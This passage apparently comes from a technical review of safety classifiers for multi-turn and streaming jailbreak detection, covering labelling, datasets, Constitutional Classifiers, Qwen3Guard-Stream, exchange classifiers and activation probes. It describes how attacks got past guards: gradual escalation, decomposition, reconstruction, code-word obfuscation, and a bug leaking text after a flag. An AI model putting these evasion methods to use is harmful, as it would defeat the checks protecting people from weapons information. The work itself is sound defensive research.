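This fits the "user has tried" label, which never goes back to negative, but not the "latest message" label, where it would mark the carpet question as harmful.

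Annotators may also struggle to agree on the onset. Hu and colleagues describe gradual attacks of 6 to 34 turns in which the point of transition is hard to identify. A team could leave the turns around the onset out of the training data to avoid training the classifier on unreliable labels.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the classifier and the annotators first flagged a risk an average of 1.90 turns apart across 662 conversations. The median difference was zero, so they often picked the same turn, and a minority of large gaps, presumably from late detections, raised the average. The one-annotator rule may have widened the gaps, because it sets the onset at the turn where the most cautious annotator saw it.

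Multiple-instance learning needs only the conversation's label. In its simplest form, the classifier scores every turn, and the highest score becomes the score of the conversation:

$$P=\max_t p_t$$

Training then compares $P$ with the label. If the conversation is harmless, training lowers the highest score, and over many rounds this keeps all the scores low. If the conversation is harmful, training raises only the highest score, so the scores for the harmless opening don't change. For example, if the man's three questions up to turn 5 score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, only the 0.6 goes up.

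But if the classifier at first gives the second question the highest score, training reinforces that mistake until enough harmless examples correct it. The classifier may also learn to give high scores to anything that appears mostly in attacks, such as a refusal by the chatbot. A softer version spreads the weight over several high-scoring turns. The single-turn objective that Hu and colleagues switched off was of this kind, so their results don't show whether the method helps.

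### Public collections

Several public collections appear repeatedly in training and test sets. Teams often use only part of a collection, so some of the sizes below count only the conversations that one team used.

| Collection | Origin | Size | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | User messages written by people | 35 conversations in the *DeepContext* test | The whole conversation is an attack |
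| SafeMTData | Built with the ActorAttack method | 192 harmless conversations in Hu and colleagues' test | A whole example, harmful or harmless |
| XGuard-Train | Built with the X-Teaming method | 30,674 entries in the *DeepContext* training set | Mostly a whole example |
| Red Queen | Automated attacks that conceal the user's aim | 802 conversations in Hu and colleagues' test | The whole conversation is an attack |
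| CoSafe | Attacks whose later messages refer to earlier ones | 1,400 prompts | The whole conversation is an attack |
| SafeDialBench | People attacking a chatbot | 4,053 dialogues | The whole conversation is an attack, sorted by safety topic and method |
| WildChat | Logs of real ChatGPT users | About 1 million conversations | No attack label, and teams usually treat it as harmless |

The attack collections rarely mark the turn at which a conversation became harmful. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, notes that SafeMTData and XGuard-Train mostly provide supervision for a whole example or conversation. The datasets' creators wanted to train chatbots to respond safely, which doesn't require an onset label. A team that wants to train a classifier on every prefix has to add onset labels itself.

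Each collection also has patterns that a classifier could learn by mistake. Hu and colleagues describe Red Queen's attacks as uniformly five turns long, although their table lists five to seven. A classifier trained on Red Queen and much longer harmless chats could do well just by counting turns. Mishra and colleagues report that a larger corpus derived from CoSafe also has a length problem.

It can be hard to tell which collection a team used. Hu and colleagues took 1,003 test attacks from "XGuard", but they cite a benchmark on extremist content with that name, not the X-Teaming paper behind XGuard-Train. They describe attacks that use personas and role-play, which isn't enough to identify the source.

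WildChat is a good source of ordinary traffic, but it also contains jailbreak templates. If a team labels all of it safe, the classifier will learn to treat some attacks as safe.

### The Zscaler training set

Hu and colleagues trained their classifier on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. They sort the jailbreaks into eight types:

| Type of attack | Conversations | Share of jailbreaks |
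|---|---|---|
| Framing the request as journalism, research or fiction | 24,392 | 50.5% |
| Escalating manipulation, which starts out harmful and gets more specific | 9,839 | 20.4% |
| Gradual escalation from a harmless topic | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Rewording a request after a refusal | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| Decomposition into harmless-looking questions | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | 1,214 | 2.5% |
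| One harmful message late in a harmless conversation | 903 | 1.9% |
| Context narrowing | 253 | 0.5% |

The mix of attack types matters because a classifier has more examples to learn from for common types. The training data had almost 100 framing attacks for every context-narrowing attack, although context narrowing makes up 8% of the jailbreaks in the test set.

The other half of the data consists of 50,287 safe conversations, a mix of ordinary dialogue and harmless conversations that the team made to resemble attacks.

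### The DeepContext training set

The *DeepContext* training set is more than four times as large, with 437,058 sequences, but much less is public about it. About 87,000 of the sequences (roughly 20%) are malicious. The set includes both single messages and conversations, but the paper doesn't give the number of each.

The paper lists nine public sources totalling 169,657 entries. The remaining 61% of the data is undisclosed. The largest public source is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-rated dialogues, with 60,848 entries. XGuard-Train supplied 30,674, LLMail supplied 24,833 attempts to plant instructions in emails, and a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference supplied 17,289.

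Three of the harmless sources barely resemble conversations with a chatbot. PRODIGy contains 20,823 dialogues from Hollywood scripts, MultiWOZ contains 8,425 conversations between people doing tasks such as making bookings, and WikiQA contains 3,331 factual questions with answers. They add variety, but a classifier can separate a film scene from a jailbreak by style alone, so these examples teach it little about difficult cases. The undisclosed part of the data may contain more useful examples.

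*DeepContext*'s training set includes 2,034 dialogues from SafeDialBench and 1,400 entries from CoSafe, both of which are public. Neither collection would be a fair test of *DeepContext* against a classifier that hadn't trained on it.

### Harmless conversations that look like attacks

A classifier uses any feature that separates harmful from harmless conversations in its training data, even if the feature has nothing to do with harm. If 90% of the training conversations with more than 20 turns are attacks, the classifier will probably learn to treat length as a sign of an attack. But in live traffic, most conversations of that length may come from people fixing code or planning a wedding.

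Someone seeking help with an attack on a computer network often starts with general questions and moves to specific ones, as does a student learning about network security. If the training data contain only the attackers' conversations, the classifier can learn to treat increasingly specific questions as a sign of harm.

Hard negatives are harmless conversations that share these features with attacks. Hu and colleagues included conversations that become more complex over time, run very long, or contain polite follow-up questions. They included the polite ones because a user who thanks the chatbot after a refusal can look like an attacker preparing another attempt. Subramanian and colleagues go further by pairing conversations that share a setup and then split toward a harmful or a safe goal. These pairs also help with the prefix problem, because the shared opening appears once with each label,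 so the classifier can't lower its loss by treating the opening as evidence of harm.

In mental health, the difficult cases are safe messages about distressing subjects. The safe part of the *MindGuard* training data includes histories of trauma, metaphors such as drowning in work, and passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without intent to act) when the patient has strong protective factors (circumstances that lower the risk). Without such examples, a classifier could learn to flag every mention of death, and people might stop telling the chatbot how they feel.

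The argument for hard negatives is convincing, but there are few direct measurements of their effect. Hu and colleagues didn't train a version without hard negatives. They attribute the extra false alarms from their self-attention-only version to harmless instructional conversations that are structured like attacks. This is consistent with the argument, although that version was also trained on hard negatives.

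The overall false-positive rate is also a poor guide to the rate on difficult cases. About 1,440 of the 8,182 safe test conversations are hard negatives or discussions of security and other sensitive subjects. If all 231 false alarms came from these, their false-positive rate would be 16%. An operator whose customers are programmers or security researchers would find a separate figure for these conversations more useful.

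### Whether multi-turn data improve a guard

None of these studies isolates the benefit of training on conversations instead of single messages. Kim's experiment comes closest, but it compares full conversations with lists of the user's messages from the same conversations, so both versions learned from multi-turn data.

Kasundra and colleagues would have had enough data for such a comparison. *AprielGuard* has 327,714 training examples, of which 160,099 are conversations and the rest are standalone texts. The main results cover the finished model and other companies' guards, but not a version trained only on standalone texts. The "conversation" group also includes single exchanges, so the number of longer dialogues is unknown.

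In the same counts, about 51% of the standalone texts are unsafe, but only 29% of the conversations are. A model could learn the shortcut that text in the form of a conversation is more likely to be safe, which could lead it to miss unsafe conversations.

All of *AprielGuard*'s training data are synthetic. Ordinary chatbots tend to refuse to write harmful examples, so *AprielGuard* and *UniGuard* both used uncensored models for some of them. *UniGuard* warns that its synthetic conversations may not capture the complexity of real systems. Other developers generate examples from a written constitution of permitted and forbidden content, which gives them more control over the subjects, though the conversations are still synthetic.

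Some evidence suggests that training on long inputs helps. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra and colleagues trained a guard on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, some with harmful material planted in them. The guard caught 96% of the unsafe texts and flagged 1% of the safe ones, but its recall fell to 78% when it wrote out its reasoning first. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that most guards lose much of their recall on very long inputs. However, no other guard was tested on the same texts as Kasundra's, and the planted material may have been easy to find.

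*MindGuard* did well with far fewer examples. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe messages, its larger version flags 3.1% of the safe ones (about 34 messages), compared with 6.6% (about 72) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The test has only 42 unsafe messages, so the exact gap is uncertain. *MindGuard* was also trained on the three clinical categories used in the test, so the improvement could come from better definitions of risk rather than from the multi-turn format.

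A fair experiment would train two copies of one classifier, one on single messages and the other on conversations, with the same subjects, amount of text and share of harmful examples. Both would then read the same test conversations, with thresholds set so that each flags the same share of harmless ones. If the copy trained on conversations caught more gradual attacks but did no better on blunt requests, the gain would probably come from learning how turns fit together.

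## Checking a response while it is being generated

Chatbots usually show a response as the model writes it. If a classifier can judge only complete responses, the operator must either show the text immediately and risk the user copying a harmful part before it is removed, or hold the text back until the check is done, which makes every user wait. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "full detection" for judging only complete responses. The alternative is partial detection, which judges a response while it is still unfinished.

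An operator could run an ordinary guard model on the unfinished text every few words. But these models are trained on complete texts, so they tend to stop harmful responses late, according to Li and colleagues. They also have to reprocess the text from the start at each check, whereas a streaming classifier reuses its earlier computation and processes each token once.

### One score per token

At each new token $x_t$, a streaming classifier outputs the probability that the response is harmful, given the text so far:

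$$p_t = P(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

If $p_t$ reaches the threshold, the system stops the model and the user gets no more text.

A single high score is enough to end a response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the same rule in its tests of three streaming guards, counting a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. Each extra token is another chance for a false alarm, just as each extra piece is in chunked detection.

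In the invented example below, the harmless response is a line from a recipe, and each word counts as one token. The threshold is 0.5.

| Token | Harmless response | Score | Average of last 3 | Harmful response, score | Average of last 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stir | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | sauce | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | then | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
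| 5 | kill | **0.91** | 0.33 | **0.75** | 0.28 |
| 6 | the | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.85 | **0.55** |
| 7 | heat | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 8 | after | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 9 | ten | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10 | minutes | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Without averaging, the classifier stops the recipe at "kill". With averaging, the score never gets above 0.42, so the recipe continues. But averaging also delays the stop in the harmful response, from the fifth token to the sixth. A longer window would delay it further. If the scores jumped from 0 to 0.9 and stayed there, a 16-token average would not reach 0.5 until the ninth high score.

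Published systems use several versions of this idea:

- Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, they switch to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it needs only one stored number.
- Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, flag a response only when two tokens in a row look harmful or borderline.
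- Li and colleagues stop the model after a total of $k$ harmful tokens, where the operator chooses $k$. A larger $k$ causes fewer false alarms and more misses.

The last two rules can give the same results in a short example. With $k = 2$, both would let the recipe continue and stop the harmful response at the sixth token. They differ in a long response because Li and colleagues' count never goes down. A second isolated spike 400 words after "kill" would end the response under their rule but not under the two-in-a-row rule.

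### Training data from a written constitution

Much of this work builds on Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025 (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A beginner would need help with many steps to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is much less useful than one that works for nearly all of them.

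The constitution is a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. The permitted list also includes harmful content on other subjects, such as making a fake ID and hacking into a hospital, because this classifier has to learn to detect only chemical weapons.

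Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into training data in four steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote prompts covering the categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless responses to the prompts. Another model filtered out any refusals, which would otherwise have ended up among the harmful examples.
3. The team augmented the data by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the chatbot's instructions, and adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. These changes keep the meaning, so the label stays the same.
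4. They added ordinary harmless prompts and responses, which contractors had supplied.

The team can cover a new threat by editing the lists and generating new data. The permitted list is as important as the forbidden one. In one experiment, adding data generated from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included harmless examples from contractors. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the classifier learns to separate the harmless queries used to set the threshold from harmful ones. An operator can then lower the threshold without stopping more harmless users.

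### Training the output classifier

The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt inside a template that describes the task and gives its verdict as the next word. The output classifier has a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state into a score at every token.

The team also tried next-word verdicts for the output classifier. These were somewhat more accurate, but the team chose the value head because it made streaming simpler.

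Its training loss for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy between that label and the prediction at token $t$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

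There are two ways to define $p_t$. It can be the score at token $t$, or the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the raw score at token $s$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The maximum is closer to how the classifier works in use, because the system can't take back a decision to stop. It also penalizes false spikes much more. In the recipe, the score of 0.91 at "kill" adds 2.4 to the loss at that token. With the maximum, it adds 2.4 at each of the last six tokens, because the highest score so far stays at 0.91.

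Training on the maximum token score gives a signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the individual token scores and gradually switched to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

Neither definition solves the problem of harmless openings being labeled harmful, which affects both the tokens of a response and the prefixes of a conversation.

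Cunningham and colleagues later addressed this by weighting each token's loss by $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score and $\tau$ is a setting they fixed at 1. A token with a score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of a token with a score of −3. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, but a confident false alarm adds a lot. They tested this on a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations. Weighting and averaging each reduced the number of attacks it missed, and using both worked best.

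### How much of the conversation the classifiers read

The input classifier reads the whole dialogue and uses a template to check whether any turn so far, from either speaker, requests or contains chemical-weapons information. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the response about 600.

The output classifier reads only the response. Sharma and colleagues call it an output-only classifier, and their compute calculation for it counts only the response's tokens. It can't connect a response to the question that prompted it or to anything the chatbot wrote earlier. If a user and a chatbot agree to call a dangerous chemical "vanilla", the response could look like a cooking recipe. To cover this gap, the team trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. Attackers later found ways around this arrangement, so Anthropic turned to a classifier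 that reads the response together with its input.

The paper doesn't give the share of multi-turn conversations in the training data. The clearest source of them is automated red teaming, in which a language model plans a multi-stage attack and then writes the messages. When the team used these attacks, they added a similar number of harmless conversations about the same subjects, and the two together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Some of the harmless conversations had only one turn. The contractors' data may have included more multi-turn conversations.

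The prototype's training data included these attacks. The team left them out of the training data for the later version, which produced the best-known figures, because the harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. The later version could read long conversations, but it may have been trained on few requests that build up over several turns.

### Two systems behind the headline results

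The results from early 2025 come from several versions of the system, which are easy to confuse. Newer systems have since replaced all of them.

| | Prototype | Improved version, same subjects | Improved version, chemical weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | People trying to break it | A sample of those people's prompts | Automated jailbreaks |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% wrongly flagged | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |

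Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty program for the prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The program offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

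This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to break, since the participants knew how the system was built and learned which answers had passed. They also tried gradual escalation and decomposition, but the paper doesn't report how well each type of attack worked, so recall on gradual attacks can't be calculated from this result. The prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, and refusing that much would stop many attacks by itself.

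Two strategies were common among the most successful reports. Some participants reworded a question to sound innocent, for example by replacing the name of a poison with a general term. Others asked for very long answers, which were more likely to include something on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues regard both mainly as ways to exploit the grading. That seems right for the long answers, but an innocent-sounding question that gets useful instructions is a real failure of the classifier.

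A software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. 128 tokens is close to a hundred words, enough for a short set of instructions, so an operator has to test both that the classifier flags a response and that the text then stops.

The team also replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts with parts of the system removed. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the chatbot's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The 14% is low partly because participants had changed their questions to get past the classifiers, and the changed questions often didn't get the forbidden information even from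 an unguarded model.

### The 0.38% figure

The version for chemical weapons used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot alone blocked 14%. The attempts used techniques that the team had left out when augmenting the training data. But they covered only ten questions, and nobody adapted them to this version, as the bounty hunters had done with the prototype.

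On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% on those from GPQA, which are written at a graduate level. A service for chemists would therefore have far more trouble with this classifier than an ordinary chatbot would. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

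The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from token prices, assuming that the output classifier runs once on the finished response, so the figure doesn't measure the delay in a live stream. By December 2025, a newer system reported by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of production traffic. Its compute overhead was 3.5% of the overhead of an input-and-output design like the one from January.

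Most of the automated tests judged complete responses, so the team also checked whether the classifier stopped responses early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks. For each response that the output classifier blocked, the team cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, and a language model judged the part before the cut. That part, which the user would already have received, was harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attacks.

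That is a small leak for one response. But the judge compared each fragment with a full answer, so it might have rated a fragment with one useful step as harmless. An attacker could collect such fragments over several turns, and the output classifier carries nothing over from earlier responses.

### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers, but anyone can download Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025. It comes in the same three sizes as the ordinary Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues attached two classification heads to the final layer of a Qwen3 language model. One classifies the user's prompt once it is complete. The other assigns every token of the response a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

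The model processes the prompt before the response, so the response head can use both. This is an advantage over Anthropic's first output classifier, which used only the response.

The training labels are also different. Instead of copying the label of the complete response to every token, Zhao and colleagues looked for the token where the harm begins:

1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models continue it from there.
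2. The ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the continuations. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged the text up to that token without guessing what would come next.
4. The first token that failed both checks became the boundary. It and all later tokens got the label of the complete response, and the earlier ones counted as safe.

The third step is necessary because continuations can be misleading. After "To get into the building at night, first", nearly every continuation might be harmful, although the user has learned nothing yet. With the second check, the label changes only when the text so far is itself harmful. This handles harmless openings more carefully than changing the loss does, but it takes a lot of computation. At ten continuations per token, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations.

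Li and colleagues used a much less laborious labeling method for their own monitor. A language model labeled each sentence, and they marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor read only 18% of a response on average, and its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) was above 0.95.

Their dataset probably made early detection easy. Almost 99% of the harmful responses answered openly harmful prompts, which the monitor could also read. Most harmless responses to such prompts are probably refusals, which are usually recognizable from their first few words. If the harm appears only in the last paragraph of an answer to an innocent question, no monitor can find it in the first 18% of the response.

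### What streaming costs in accuracy and delay

Zhao and colleagues compared the streaming version with the ordinary Qwen3Guard, which reads the complete response. These are the average F1 scores on English responses:

| Parameters | Complete response | Streaming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | −2.8 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | −1.9 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | −2.8 |

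On responses in Chinese and other languages, the losses were between 1.8 and 3.6 points. All these averages are somewhat inflated, because for each test set the researchers counted "controversial" labels as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score. They did this for both versions, so the differences between them are more reliable than the scores.

To measure how late the classifier flags a response, annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses. The classifier raised its first flag in that sentence about 86% of the time. A long sentence can still reveal a lot before the flag. The researchers also removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining cases were probably clearer than average.

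The classifier was slower to detect unsafe content in 569 examples that included the model's reasoning before its answer, catching it within 128 tokens in only about 67% of them. Reasoning text is informal and often considers an idea before rejecting it, so it is harder to identify the point where it becomes harmful.

None of these test sets focuses on gradual escalation. The results show that the classifier can recognize harm soon after it appears in a response, but not whether it can use earlier turns to judge that response. Dilution may also return when responses are very long.

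An operator can reduce the leak by holding back a little text. Zhao and colleagues combined the classifier with CARE, a method by Hu and colleagues that keeps a buffer of 40 tokens. When the classifier flags something, the system deletes the recent text and has the chatbot try again, up to five times. In their test, users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens per response, or 101 when the chatbot reasoned first. A 40-token buffer would cover most short delays in the classifier's reaction, but not delays of more than 128 tokens.

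## Judging a response together with the conversation that led to it

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the conversation and the new response separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR) describes two kinds of attack that this separation allowed.

In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, scatters them through a long, ordinary input and has the model put them back together. The input classifier may not flag the input, because the complete question first appears in the model's output. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals harmless names. The prompt contains the key for decoding the answer.

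These tricks make the task harder for the model, so its answers get worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under two attacks that combined splitting with disguise, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%. A would-be weapon maker would therefore get less reliable instructions. But one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce it less.

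### Reading the response in context

Their solution is an exchange classifier, which judges the response while reading the conversation that led to it. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt and any earlier conversation, and can stop the request before the model answers.
2. As the model writes, it reads the new text in batches, each time in the context of everything that came before.
3. If its score reaches the threshold, the system cuts the response off.

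When a code word such as "vanilla" stands for a dangerous chemical, the exchange classifier reads the recipe together with the agreement that set up the code. It is also more likely to catch reconstruction attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the response begins, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in ways that resemble the ciphers the classifier has learned to block.

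The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team had fine-tuned an ordinary input classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they ran it on the response as well. This probably worked because the input classifiers were already meant to find forbidden content in any turn from either speaker, and an unfinished response is another turn. An operator with a similar input classifier could try this without collecting new data.

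The disadvantage is that the safeguards need 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model reads the output instead of the smaller model used in the older design.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic paid outside participants to attack both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

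| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from participants | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Protected model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |

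The rate fell by about half, but with so few vulnerabilities this could be luck. If the two designs were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226/921, or 24.5%, chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The chance that two or fewer would do so is

$$P(X \le 2) = \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^k \, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

If the exchange classifier were no better, a result at least this favorable to it would therefore still happen about one time in four. The calculation also assumes that participants found each vulnerability independently, but someone who finds one working attack will probably try variations on it, which makes the evidence even weaker.

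The two designs also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because the 2025 work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That is reasonable, but Claude Opus 4 may have refused more of the questions on its own, and the counts don't separate its refusals from the classifier's effect.

The way they counted queries could have a small effect too. They included only participants with more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people using the free access for other things. A stricter classifier puts more people above that threshold, which adds queries to the total and makes the vulnerability rate look lower.

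Later tests of two more Anthropic systems that read the response in context strengthen the case. Participants found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one system and a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the other. Together, the three systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The same calculation then gives about 0.045. The three systems differ in other ways, and pooling them after the results are known favors the idea. Still, the counts agree with the reasoning about disguised answers, so context probably helps, though it is hard to say by how much.

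The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic in its first week of deployment, compared with 0.073% for the older design, so its result didn't come from blocking more people.

### A small classifier in front of a large one

To reduce compute, the team built a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange, and only the exchanges it flags go to a larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some compute but doesn't affect the user, so the operator can set a low threshold for flagging.

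The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. A factor of three came from a newer version of the large classifier and more efficient software, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

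In a cascade, the large classifier reads only the exchanges that the small classifier flags, so the cascade misses any attack the small one passes. To limit this risk, the team set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests. A new kind of attack could still get past it.

The cascade's vulnerability rate was 0.0088 per thousand queries, almost the same as the exchange classifier's. None of the five attacks got answers to all eight questions in the required detail. However, expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a bounty program that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

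### Using the protected model's own activations

Most of the cascade's cost came from the small classifier, so the team replaced it with a linear probe. While a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. Normally the system discards them after use. A probe turns them into a score with a single weighted sum:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns. The activations depend on everything the model has read so far, so even this simple sum can use information from the whole conversation.

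A probe's weighted sum takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. But an operator has to train a new probe for each new model, and anyone who accesses a model through an ordinary API can't use one.

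The 16-token average that smooths these scores in training is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and then declined, presumably because averaging over a longer window hides short harmful passages.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get weapons information, none of whom had contributed training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer of the model, and using fewer layers consistently made it worse. At the same refusal rate on ordinary chats, the probe did better than the small external classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Test exchanges were limited to 20,000 tokens, so these results don't cover longer ones.

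### Why harmless openings go unpunished

Each training exchange has only one label, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange counts as harmful here too. The full form of the softmax-weighted loss, which deals with this, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\tau$ is 1, as before. The weights in each exchange add up to one, and the tokens with the highest scores get most of the weight.

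Suppose the averaged scores at four points in an exchange are −4, −4, −2 and 3. The last point gets 99% of the weight. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.55 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 0.80 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give low scores to the opening and a high score to the harmful part. Equal weights would penalize it heavily for the low scores, but softmax weights hardly penalize it. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm that would have stopped the response, and softmax weights penalize it almost four times as much as equal weights do.

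Giving everything a low score doesn't avoid the penalty. If the probe scored −4 throughout a harmful exchange, all the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02. Training would then raise the scores until some part of the exchange scored higher than the rest.

The method resembles multiple-instance learning with a softened maximum, and it has a similar weakness. Early in training, all the scores are close to zero, so the weights are nearly equal and the loss penalizes harmless openings too. The loss can concentrate on the harmful parts only once the probe scores them higher than the rest. In the team's experiments, the method still worked better than training on the highest score so far, an approach Anthropic used in 2025.

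### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the response would continue, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. If the probe score were 4 and the classifier score stayed the same, the final score would be 0.85 and the system would stop the response.

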